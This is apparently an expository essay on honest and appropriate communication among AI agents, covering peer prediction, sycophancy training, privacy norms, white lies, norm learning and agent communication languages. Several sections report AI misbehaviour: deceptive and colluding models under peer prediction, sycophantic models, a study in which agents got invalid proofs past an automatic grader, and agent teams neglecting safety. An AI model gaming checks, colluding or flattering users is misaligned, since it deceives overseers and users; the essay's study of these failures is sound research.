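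These results are a good reason not to introduce peer prediction where agents are already honest. They are weaker evidence about a monitor that earns a fee for each truck, because the players on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying. Gao and colleagues also cite a more encouraging survey by Leslie John and colleagues, in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when it used the truth serum.

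Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and found limited and generally weak evidence that they improve accuracy. One of the better results comes from a trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. Participants who were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a group of expert forecasters were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who were simply asked. But the first group probably took the experts' forecasts as a good substitute for the truth, and two ordinary monitors have less reason to see each other's reports that way.

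### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model in place of the manager. Several models answer the same question, and a further model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after it reads another's. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is the answer to predict, the score is

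$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

An answer therefore scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict. The researchers had 37,079 questions and used the correct answers only to check the results.

In their training experiment, they first made Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

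A small expert was often better than a large one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert too weak to answer a question itself has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. The table compares how closely these scores and the ratings of a model acting as an ordinary judge tracked whether answers were correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, judge |
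|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The last two correlations for peer prediction are negative, which means that with those experts, correct answers tended to score worse than incorrect ones. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why these are negative. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by testing it on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some answers that people can check.

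The method can also fail when many of the models deceive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one member was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two members were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The researchers' proofs cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

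Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to change their answers to please a user. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one model under the same pressure from the user. Each response gave an answer and predicted how many people would say "true", and its truth serum score was its reward.

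On 100 test questions, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its answer under pressure 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of four other models, one improved on this test and three changed little, though some of these had less room to improve. Training on correct answers worked slightly better and took about one-eightieth of the computing power, so the truth serum makes sense mainly when correct answers are scarce.

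The method may not have worked for the reason Prelec's theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score did, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to everything. A variant of the truth serum with stronger guarantees for small groups didn't help. The researchers suspect that giving rarer answers higher rewards is what matters. They ran each experiment only once.

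Mytsyk and colleagues also identify two kinds of collusion that the truth serum doesn't penalise. If all 64 responses repeat the user's opinion and predict that everyone will, they all score zero, so the model learns nothing from that question and keeps flattering the user. If every response gives the opposite of what the model believes, the scores are the same as if every response were honest. They expect training to avoid the second kind because models start out mostly honest.

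### Honest reports of wrong beliefs

Even when these methods work perfectly, they reward agents for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, which makes this a particular risk for them. Models also tend to choose the same answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 models by how unusual their answers are. For 13 of the top 15, at most 8% of their answers were ones that no other model gave.

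Shared errors can even make lying more rewarding than honesty. Suppose a software update makes every camera in the yard show "free", and only *a* notices. It can see through a window that dock 3 is occupied, but it expects *c* to report "free", so peer prediction rewards it more for saying "free" as well. The same problem arises whenever an agent knows something about its peers' reports that it has no way to tell the manager. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for that information separately. Here the manager could ask *a* whether the cameras are working.

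The manager could also send someone to look at a few docks. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule works even if the manager checks only some of the reports, since *a* doesn't know which ones. If the manager checks one report in twenty and multiplies the payment by twenty, *a*'s expected payment is the same as if the manager checked them all. Reporting honestly is then *a*'s best strategy whatever the other monitors report, and *a* has a reason to get its camera fixed.

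## When a message is socially appropriate

Paying monitors for accurate reports won't stop them from saying things that they have no business saying. Besides truth and sincerity, a setting can demand that the speaker has the authority to order, permit or declare something, that the information suits whoever receives it, and that the speaker shows some tact. A true and sincere message can fail any of these demands:

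- The cleaning robot correctly announces that dock 3 is free, but only the yard manager may release docks.
- Agent *a* tells *b* that dock 3 is free because inspectors turned away a rival haulier's spoiled meat. Reporting free docks is *a*'s job, but *b* has no right to know about the meat.
- A trainee driver asks *a* how well she backed into dock 3. Over a channel that the whole yard can hear, *a* answers that it was terrible.

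Habermas's rightness claim covers all three cases, but *a* needs different information to avoid each mistake.

### Authority

Logicians describe rules about conduct with deontic logic, which G. H. von Wright introduced in 1951. Write $O\,p$ for "the rules require *p*", which holds if *p* is true in every world where everyone follows the rules. Something is permitted if the rules don't require its opposite:

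$$P\,p \;=\; \neg O \neg p$$

By this definition, the robot may announce docks unless a rule forbids it. Philosophers call this weak permission and contrast it with strong permission, which somebody has to grant. Software that handles sensitive operations usually requires strong permission. But a robot that needed strong permission for every message couldn't report a fire unless somebody had anticipated fires and permitted it to report them.

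The manager has more than permission. When she says that dock 3 is released to *b*, it is released because she said so. Searle explained such facts by rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", and Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot built a logic for these rules in 1996. If *m* is the manager and *r* is "dock 3 is released to *b*", the yard has the rule

$$\mathit{Say}_{mb}\,r \;\Rightarrow_{\text{yard}}\; r,$$

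where the arrow means "counts in the yard as making it the case that". No such rule covers the robot, so its announcement releases nothing. Orders work in a similar way. If the manager tells *b* to send a truck, her message counts as creating an obligation for *b* to send one.

The power to release a dock is different from permission to do so. Suppose the yard's owner forbids the manager to release dock 3 today, and she does it anyway. She has broken a rule, but the release still takes effect and *b* can rely on it. If the owner had taken away her power instead, the release would have no effect, and *b* would have to check her current powers before sending a truck. A designer should therefore prefer to forbid releases where hearers need to act quickly, and to remove the power where a wrong release would be dangerous.

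An agent's powers often come from other declarations. Agent *a* can make official dock reports because the manager appointed it, and she could appoint it because the owner hired her. Searle thought that such chains end in collective acceptance, so the owner's word has authority because people in the yard accept that it does.

### Who may learn what

Information about the spoiled meat is a matter of privacy, even though the inspectors and the haulier both know about it. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). Changing one of these can make an acceptable message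 unacceptable. In the table, *a* is always the sender and the rival haulier is always the subject.

| Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety officer | Condition of the load | The law requires a report | Yes |
| *b* | Condition of the load | *a* volunteers it | No |
| *b* | Condition of the load | The haulier has consented | Yes |
| *b* | Which dock the haulier has left | Routine dock report | Yes |

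In 2006 Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum turned the theory into a logic with two kinds of norm. A positive norm allows a message if some condition holds, and a negative norm allows it only if some condition holds. A message must satisfy at least one positive norm and all the negative ones. For example, a positive norm might let *a* tell *b* about any dock, while a negative norm lets *a* mention a haulier's load only with the haulier's consent.

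Checking messages one at a time can miss what hearers infer from them. If *b* knows that the rival had booked dock 3 until noon and hears at nine o'clock that "dock 3 is free", it can infer that something went wrong. The message reveals part of the secret even though it satisfies every norm in the table.

An agent may also lack the facts that the norms refer to. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that a chatbot usually has no information about who it is talking to or whether its audience is one person or a crowd. They think this is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines. Telling the chatbot more about its users would help, but some of the most useful facts, such as age or race, are sensitive. Leibo and colleagues recommend using contextual integrity to decide which of these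 facts the chatbot should get. They also suggest avoiding the question by building many specialised chatbots, since somebody who opens a comedy-writing app has already revealed what kind of language they expect.

### Tact

The trainee driver asked for *a*'s opinion, and *a* is entitled to give it. The difficulty is that an informative answer will hurt her. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model a speaker who weighs three goals when choosing a remark *w* about a performance whose true quality is *s*:

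$$U(w) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\ln P(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}[V(s)\mid w] + \omega_{\text{pres}}\ln P(\varphi \mid w) - C(w)$$

The probabilities are the hearer's beliefs after hearing the remark. The first term is high if the hearer can work out how good the performance really was. The second is how good the hearer will think it was, and so how pleased they will be. The third is high if the remark makes the hearer attribute to the speaker $\varphi$, the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen as having. $C(w)$ is the effort of saying the remark, which grows with its length. The $\omega$s are the weights of the three goals.

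The hearer in this model knows that speakers are sometimes just being nice, so "amazing" convinces her less than "terrible" does.

Suppose the driver's reversing deserves 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. The hearer's reactions below are invented, but Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54) for speakers who try to be both informative and kind. The extra word in "not terrible" lowers that message's utility by 0.1.

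| Remark | Chance she realises it was a 0 | Score she expects | Chance she thinks *a* is both honest and kind | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% | 0.10 | 10% | −1.27 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 15% | 1.45 | 50% | **−1.00** |
| "It was amazing" | 5% | 2.60 | 20% | −1.66 |

The second remark scores highest because of the third goal. If *a* cared only about informing her and pleasing her, with the weights of 0.54 and 0.46 that the researchers estimated for a two-goal model, "terrible" would score −0.01 and both alternatives would score below −0.4. Speakers in the model choose each remark with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U(w)}$. With all three goals and a $\lambda$ of 4, *a* would say "it wasn't terrible" 71% of the time.

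To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States short stories, such as one in which Bob asks Ann how good his poem was. The stories stated what Ann thought, on the same scale from 0 to 3, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants picked what she would most likely say by combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants chose more negated remarks, such as "it wasn't terrible", than when she had only one of these goals.

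The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices. A model without the goal of pleasing the hearer accounted for 96%, but a comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full one by at least 50,000 to 1. The researchers had not told participants that Ann cared how she came across, but inferred this goal from their answers. It had the largest weight in all three conditions, even when Ann was supposed only to inform.

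These results are about a fictional speaker, Ann, who had only a few remarks to choose from. She couldn't praise a good line or say that poems are hard to write, as real speakers often do to avoid the conflict.

### White lies

The phrase "indirect speech" understates the conflict between kindness and sincerity. If *a* thinks the reversing was terrible and tells the driver it wasn't, *a* is saying something it believes to be false and wants the driver to believe. The remark is therefore a lie under Sakama and colleagues' definition, though a milder one than "amazing".

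Defenders of white lies argue that this does little harm, because the driver feels better, no important decision depends on the answer, and she may have been asking for reassurance. If both treat the answer as a courtesy, *a* may not intend her to believe it, in which case it isn't a lie under that definition. But the answer then comforts her less, because she knows *a* would have said it whether or not it was true.

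Immanuel Kant rejected lying altogether, even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Sissela Bok made a less extreme case against white lies in *Lying* (1978). She argued that people who tell them judge each one separately and from their own point of view, and so overlook how the lies add up and affect trust. This objection applies more strongly to software than to people, because one program may give the same answer to thousands of drivers. Every driver, including those who had earned the program's praise, would then have reason to discount it.

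The driver also needs to improve before she hits the crane. Yoon and colleagues' model leaves this out because it counts only how good the remark makes her feel about her performance now. They suggest that a version that included later effects could explain why it is often kind to be informative. In that version, much of the conflict disappears, and the rest is mostly about timing and wording. For example, *a* could tell her privately that she started turning too late. White lies are easiest to defend when the hearer can't use the truth, such as when somebody asks about a speech they will never give again.

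Studies of how language models balance honesty and kindness have had mixed results. In 2025 Sonia Murthy and colleagues fitted Yoon and colleagues' model to language models and found that reasoning models gave more weight to informing the hearer than to pleasing them. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues presented 11 models with moral conflicts from either party's side, and in about half the cases the models told whichever party was asking that they weren't in the wrong. The results may differ because Murthy and colleagues asked about a fictional speaker's choice of words, while Cheng and colleagues' models were responding to a user with a stake in the answer, as were the models Mytsyk and colleagues tested for sycophancy in 2026. The answers Cheng and colleagues counted weren't necessarily white lies, since a model may sincerely side with whoever is telling the story.

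### How agents could learn norms

A designer could write a rule for who may release docks, but would struggle to write one for when a joke about reversing is too harsh. Leibo and colleagues call rules like the first explicit norms. People follow and enforce implicit norms, such as how close to stand to somebody, without being able to state them precisely. A developer can put explicit norms in a language model's instructions, but implicit ones usually require further training.

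In their theory, people work rather like language models. Someone deciding how to act recalls relevant memories and predicts the answers to three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The predicted answer to the last question becomes the action. In the yard, *a* might answer that the situation is an open radio channel, that *a* is a dock monitor, and that dock monitors on open channels talk only about docks.

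People judge whether a message is appropriate largely by precedent. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because others have done so. Their test is to imagine editing somebody's memories so that everyone who had ever said "hello" had said "duck duck duck" instead. If the person would now greet people with "duck duck duck", the greeting is a convention. Editing more of the memories should make the new greeting more likely. A method that people copy because it works better than the alternatives isn't a convention.

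A norm also needs sanctions, which in this theory are any expressions of approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions across the whole community encourages it or discourages the alternative. The agents who learn from a sanction are mostly bystanders. If the manager rebukes the robot for announcing dock 3, every agent that hears about it learns something about what robots may say, even if the robot wasn't listening.

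This explains why appropriateness varies with context, can change quickly and is often arbitrary, and why one agent can't change a norm alone. But an agent that learns from disapproval has to know whose disapproval counts. In 2016 a group of users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive language. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system should judge whether its users are trustworthy sources and test a newly learned norm before acting on it. Learning norms therefore can't replace rules about authority, since the agent needs some of those rules to begin learning.

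If agents talk mostly to each other, they could develop norms of their own. They might sanction each other by restricting access to data, computing power or the network. Leibo and colleagues warn that such norms could drift from human values if people cannot sanction the machines.

### Do norms need reasons?

An agent that can predict disapproval may not know the reason for it. Suppose monitors have often heard the manager rebuke agents for giving away the refrigerated dock when a load of meat was due. If a load of vaccines then arrives, an agent that understands that the dock keeps things cold will hold it for the vaccines, but one that has only learned the pattern of rebukes may not.

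In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise this kind of objection against systems that represent values as preferences or plain text. A ranking of options doesn't show whether somebody chose from conviction, social pressure or addiction. It would also make the abolition of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste. They propose "thick models of value", which record how values and norms support each other, so that a system can apply them to new cases and tell a considered change of mind from manipulation. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical. The objection also applies to any agent that learns norms only from sanctions, though they don't direct it at Leibo and colleagues.

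Leibo and colleagues could reply that giving reasons also follows norms, and that communities differ in which arguments they accept. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would agree on values. They think courts, compromise and habit hold societies together despite lasting disagreement. Habermas, by contrast, made agreement the test of a valid norm.

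They also criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. A defender can answer that the AI would act only where those wishes agree, so people wouldn't have to agree on everything. Leibo and colleagues disagree more deeply because they think norms and institutions produce many of people's values, so there may be no fixed set of wishes to extrapolate.

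Leibo and colleagues are probably right that agents will have to work among people who never agree. But an agent can't use a theory of how norms arise to decide which ones to resist. Leibo and colleagues accept this, and note that people once considered slavery appropriate. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of 281 papers, separates socially enforced norms from values and moral judgments. An agent that could draw this distinction might follow a yard's rule and still report that the rule is unfair to some hauliers.

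### Learning from public sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn what their group disapproves of. The agents move around a simulated world and can zap each other with a beam. An agent zapped twice within a short time loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps. Whenever one agent could zap another, every agent gets a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. The record counts not firing as approval.

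Each agent trains a classifier on the record to estimate the probability $\Psi$ that the group would punish what it sees. It then receives an extra internal reward for punishing as the group does:

$$\text{extra reward} = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't punish}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so the penalty for a mistaken punishment was larger than the reward for a correct one. The agents received no direct reward for obeying the norm. They learned to obey it because being zapped reduced their reward.

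In one game, agents eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so everyone gains if the group plants a single colour. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and half the agents prefer red while the other half prefer green. An agent's colour shows what it last planted, and turns grey when it has been eating without planting. In 20 runs, groups with the classifier usually settled on one colour, and they collected more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The classifier changed whom agents punished, but it didn't make them punish less often.

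Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned that blue was the rule and reinforced it. The method therefore strengthens whatever pattern appears first, whether or not it is good.

Two further experiments used another game, about cleaning up pollution. Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the public record. The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a while. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose and then fell, possibly because the agents forgot how to punish an offence that had become rare. This is a serious limitation if norms change as quickly as Leibo and colleagues think they do, because an agent whose classifier has stopped learning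 will keep enforcing the old rule.

All the agents also had common knowledge of which actions were punishments. In the yard, *b* might decline dock 3 because it disapproves of the robot's announcement or because its truck has a flat tyre. Treating silence as approval is similarly risky, because perhaps nobody noticed the offence.

### When agents report each other

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, describes a group of language-model agents that tried to enforce a rule against cheating. The researchers wanted to see how 100 agents would collaborate on proving 71 mathematical conjectures. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), the agents could use a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. They were instructed not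 to cheat and told that any agent that tried would have its work rejected.

After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 of the problems honestly. One agent then found a way to get invalid proofs accepted, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. About 14% of the agents broke the rule, and about a quarter opposed them. The Indian Express reports that the opposing agents checked suspicious proofs, warned others publicly and privately, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes to the checking system.

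More agents tried to stop the cheating than took part in it, but they didn't succeed in time. The instructions included a threat of a penalty, but only the automatic grader could impose one, and it accepted the invalid proofs. The system then put every accepted proof into the library for the other agents to study. An agent that learned norms from consequences, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do, would have concluded that the group approved of the cheating. The objectors could complain, but under the rules a complaint didn't count as a rejection.

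The researchers recommend graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher for repeat offenders, and procedures for agents to make rules together. They also argue against cutting off communication, because agents might then set up channels that nobody monitors. In this study, open channels carried both the warnings and the cheat, and a single run without a comparison group can't show which effect is larger.

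### Giving one agent the job

Agents may also fail to enforce a standard because each leaves it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two.

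Teams let more patients go untreated than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a dangerous fault when they found one.

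The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points more cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, across all five models. It also shows how much of that gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
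|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer who was also responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file to fix a problem. The manager wrote the document stating the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This document didn't make agents test more, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious within their own parts.

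The gap did not reliably close when every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the whole program and should fix any safety problem it found. Requiring programmers to report problems to the manager, or having agents review each other's work for safety, did not reliably close it either. So the programmers needed more than permission to act outside their own part. It helped when the task was the role of one agent only.

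The evidence is weaker for a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. A lead and a document together usually brought teams close to a single agent's results, but testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled these behaviours in the sepsis transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models working towards a shared goal. In a yard with rival hauliers, a lead that could change everyone's files would itself need oversight.

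## Agent languages that write the three claims into messages

Rival hauliers can agree in advance on what their agents' messages mean, even though they won't take orders from each other's managers. Computer scientists have designed languages for this purpose since around 1990. A message has content, such as "dock 3 is free", and a label that names the speech act, such as "inform" or "promise". Some designers define the labels by what the sender believes and intends, and others by what the sender owes the rest of the group.

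### FIPA's "inform"

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, defined its labels by belief and intention. In its standard library of 22 message types, FIPA (2002) gives each type a precondition and an intended effect. Agent *a* may inform *b* of *p* only if

$$B_a\,p \;\wedge\; \neg B_a\,(B_b\,p \,\vee\, B_b\neg p \,\vee\, U_b\,p \,\vee\, U_b\neg p),$$

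where $U_b\,p$ means that *b* is unsure of *p* but thinks it more likely than not. The intended effect is $B_b\,p$. So *a* must believe that dock 3 is free, and must not believe that *b* already has a view on the matter. It doesn't have to find out whether *b* has one.

If *a* thinks *b* already leans towards *p*, it should send "confirm" instead. If it thinks *b* believes or suspects the opposite, it should send "disconfirm". If *a* thinks *b* already believes *p*, none of the three is allowed, so *a* can't use them to repeat an agreed booking for the record.

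Under the FIPA standard, a hearer *b* that receives an "inform" from *a* may conclude $B_b B_a\,p$, that *a* believes *p*, and also that *a* wants *b* to believe it. Whether *b* then believes *p* itself, $B_b\,p$, depends on how far it trusts *a*'s sincerity and reliability. In a footnote, FIPA admits that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and leaves such cases out of scope.

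The definitions have two other gaps. The precondition doesn't mention authority, so even the cleaning robot may inform *b* about dock 3. And "agree" is only an "inform" that the sender intends to do what the other agent asked. If *a* agrees to clear dock 3 and drops the intention ten minutes later, it has still complied with the definition, because it had the intention when it sent the message.

### Why outsiders can't check it

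In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects to accounts of messages that consider only the sender's mind, because communication is public while beliefs and intentions are private. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking.

His practical objection is that nobody can verify an agent's beliefs without seeing how its designers built it, and even the full design may not be enough to determine what it believes. Suppose two monitors both store "dock 3 is free" in a list named "beliefs", but one consults the list before every decision and the other never reads it. The list's name is a poor reason to say that both monitors believe the dock is free.

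Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats verification as conformance testing, which checks whether a program follows the language's semantics whenever it sends a message. The message format is trivial to check, but checking FIPA's precondition would require a method, which nobody had, for attributing beliefs of the kind FIPA uses to arbitrary programs.

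Wooldridge avoids this problem by replacing belief with knowledge. In his definition, a program knows *p* if *p* is true in every state of the whole system that looks the same from inside the program. Suppose *a* sends its report whenever its camera variable reads "empty". A tester lists the situations in which *a* could reach that line of code with that reading. If the dock is free in all of them, *a* knows the dock is free and the program passes. If the camera can freeze, the list includes a situation with a truck in the dock, so the program fails.

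This makes the test precise, but the test no longer measures sincerity. The monitor with the frozen camera fails it even though it reports what it believes. The tester also needs *a*'s code and a model of the yard, so the method suits a certifying body better than it suits *b*.

The objection is somewhat weaker for today's language models, since Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a capable model's decisions from its stated probabilities. But *b* would have to question *a* freely to make such predictions, and a haulier has little reason to let a rival do that.

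### Singh's three commitments

Singh turns Habermas's validity claims into commitments. $\mathit{Com}(a, b, G, p)$ means that *a* is answerable to *b*, within the group *G*, for *p*. When *a* informs *b* of *p*, it takes on three commitments:

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathit{Com}(a,\,b,\,G,\;p)\\ &\mathit{Com}(a,\,b,\,G,\;B_a\,p)\\ &\mathit{Com}(a,\,G,\,G,\;\mathit{inform}(a,b,p) \rightsquigarrow p)\end{aligned}$$

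The first is that dock 3 is free, and the second is that *a* believes it. The third, which Singh calls practical, is owed to the whole group. The wavy arrow means that *p* is true whenever *a* sends this message and would also be true in similar situations. Singh describes this as a commitment that *a* has reason to know *p*.

Other messages create different commitments. In the table, $F\,p$ means that *p* will be true at some point, $R$ refers to the course that events actually take, and $E$ to at least one course they could take.

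| Message from *a* to *b* | Objective commitment, to *b* | Subjective commitment, to *b* | Practical commitment, to *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| inform *p* | $p$ | $B_a\,p$ | $\mathit{inform} \rightsquigarrow p$ |
| promise *p* | $RF\,p$ | $I_a F\,p$ | $\mathit{promise} \rightsquigarrow RF\,p$ |
| permit *p* | $EF\,p$ | $\neg I_a \neg F\,p$ | $\mathit{permit} \rightsquigarrow \neg\mathit{Com}(b, G, G, \neg RF\,p)$ |

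If *a* promises *b* that dock 3 will be empty, *a* is answerable for the dock becoming empty, for intending this, and for being able to bring it about. If the yard manager permits *b* to use dock 3, she is answerable for it being possible for *b* to use it and for not intending to prevent this. She would be insincere if she gave permission while planning to fill the dock herself. Her practical commitment is that her permission releases *b* from any commitment to keep out.

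The row for "promise" is too weak if taken literally. $F$ has no deadline, so an observer can never establish that *a* has broken a promise to empty the dock, because *a* might still do it tomorrow. The deadline has to be part of the content, as in "dock 3 is empty at noon today".

The entries for "request" list commitments of the receiver, but Singh explains that these are only what the sender expects. The robot cannot commit *b* to sending a truck just by asking. The receiver becomes committed when it accepts the request, or if it had already committed itself to honouring such requests.

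### From a message to a violation

An observer can keep a record of these commitments by reading the messages. Suppose *a* informs *b* at 9:00 that dock 3 is free. The observer, which may be another agent in the yard, records the three commitments. When *b*'s truck arrives at 9:10, there is a trailer in the dock, and *b* challenges the report. Agent *a* answers that its camera showed an empty dock. The gate log shows that the trailer arrived at 8:50 and hasn't left. The camera has been producing the same picture since 8:45.

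| What *a* was answerable for | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dock 3 was free | Gate log | Violated |
| *a* believed that it was free | The frozen picture, and *a*'s other messages | Probably kept, but nobody can be sure |
| *a* had reason to know | The frozen picture, and a ruling by the yard manager | Violated |

Singh gives each kind of commitment its own test. Anyone can check a claim about the dock against the facts. An authority that the group recognises, such as an elected leader, settles institutional questions. To judge sincerity, the observer has to infer *a*'s beliefs from its other messages and actions. If *a* had told another monitor at 8:55 that dock 3 was occupied, *b* would have good evidence that *a* was lying.

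Singh concedes that this inference is reliable only under strong assumptions about how *a* works, and concludes that nobody can use the subjective commitments in open systems. His account therefore makes sincerity no easier to verify than FIPA's does. Its advantage is that *b* can still hold *a* responsible for the false report when nobody can tell whether *a* lied.

A violation can lead to a further commitment. The yard might have a rule that a monitor pays for any trip it causes by a false report. The observer would then record that *a* owes *b* the cost of the trip. Singh calls rules about commitments metacommitments and uses them to define the small society in which the agents work.

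The record also makes conversations more flexible. Engineers often specify a protocol as a finite-state machine, a diagram that shows which messages may follow each other but doesn't use their meanings. If the agents track commitments instead, they can skip messages that wouldn't change any commitment. For example, a dispatcher that has already committed itself to the manager's requests doesn't need to accept each one separately.

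### Does the practical commitment capture rightness?

For "inform", the practical commitment is about reliability. Suppose *a*'s camera has frozen on an image of an empty dock, and the dock happens to be empty. The report is true and sincere, but *a* would have sent it even if a truck had been there, so the practical commitment fails. This test is useful because the standard logic of belief couldn't distinguish such a lucky guess from knowledge.

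But it isn't what Habermas meant by rightness. The cleaning robot sees dock 3 clearly and always reports it correctly, so it keeps all three commitments even though it has no right to announce docks. A monitor that truthfully tells *b* about a rival's spoiled meat also keeps all three. An officially appointed monitor that is right 99% of the time fails, because the formula allows no false reports. The formula is stricter than Singh's own description, since an agent can have reason to know something and still occasionally be wrong.

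Authority does appear in the practical commitments for "permit", "forbid" and "declare". If the robot sends "permit", it claims that its message releases *b* from a commitment to keep out. Only the manager's message can do that, so *b* can challenge the robot and win. But this outcome depends on the message's label, because the same robot could send "inform" with the content "dock 3 is free" and leave *b* to draw its own conclusion.

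Singh's account could be extended with a metacommitment that robots don't announce docks. This would work, and a yard would probably want the rule there, among the duties attached to roles. But a robot that announced a dock would then only be breaking a rule of the yard, whereas Habermas held that every speaker claims the right to say what it says. A designer could include that claim in the message by adding a fourth commitment to "inform", that the norms of *G* allow *a* to tell *b* that *p*.

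### Belief on the public record

Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, try to keep the language of belief without any assumption about private minds. Their central notion is what a group has publicly established. Write $\mathit{Pub}_G\,p$ for "it is publicly grounded in group *G* that *p*". When *a* informs *b* of *p* in front of *G*, the effect is

$$\mathit{Pub}_G\,B_a\,p \;\wedge\; \mathit{Pub}_G\,I_a B_b\,p \;\wedge\; \mathit{Pub}_G\,B_a \neg B_b\,p.$$

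Once *a* has informed *b* of *p*, it is on record that *a* believes *p*, wants *b* to believe *p*, and thinks *b* doesn't yet believe *p*. This doesn't imply that *a* really believes *p*. Other agents may privately suspect a lie, but they can't deny that *a* has committed itself. The preconditions also depend only on the record. For example, *a* can't inform *b* of *p* if the record shows that *a* doesn't believe *p*.

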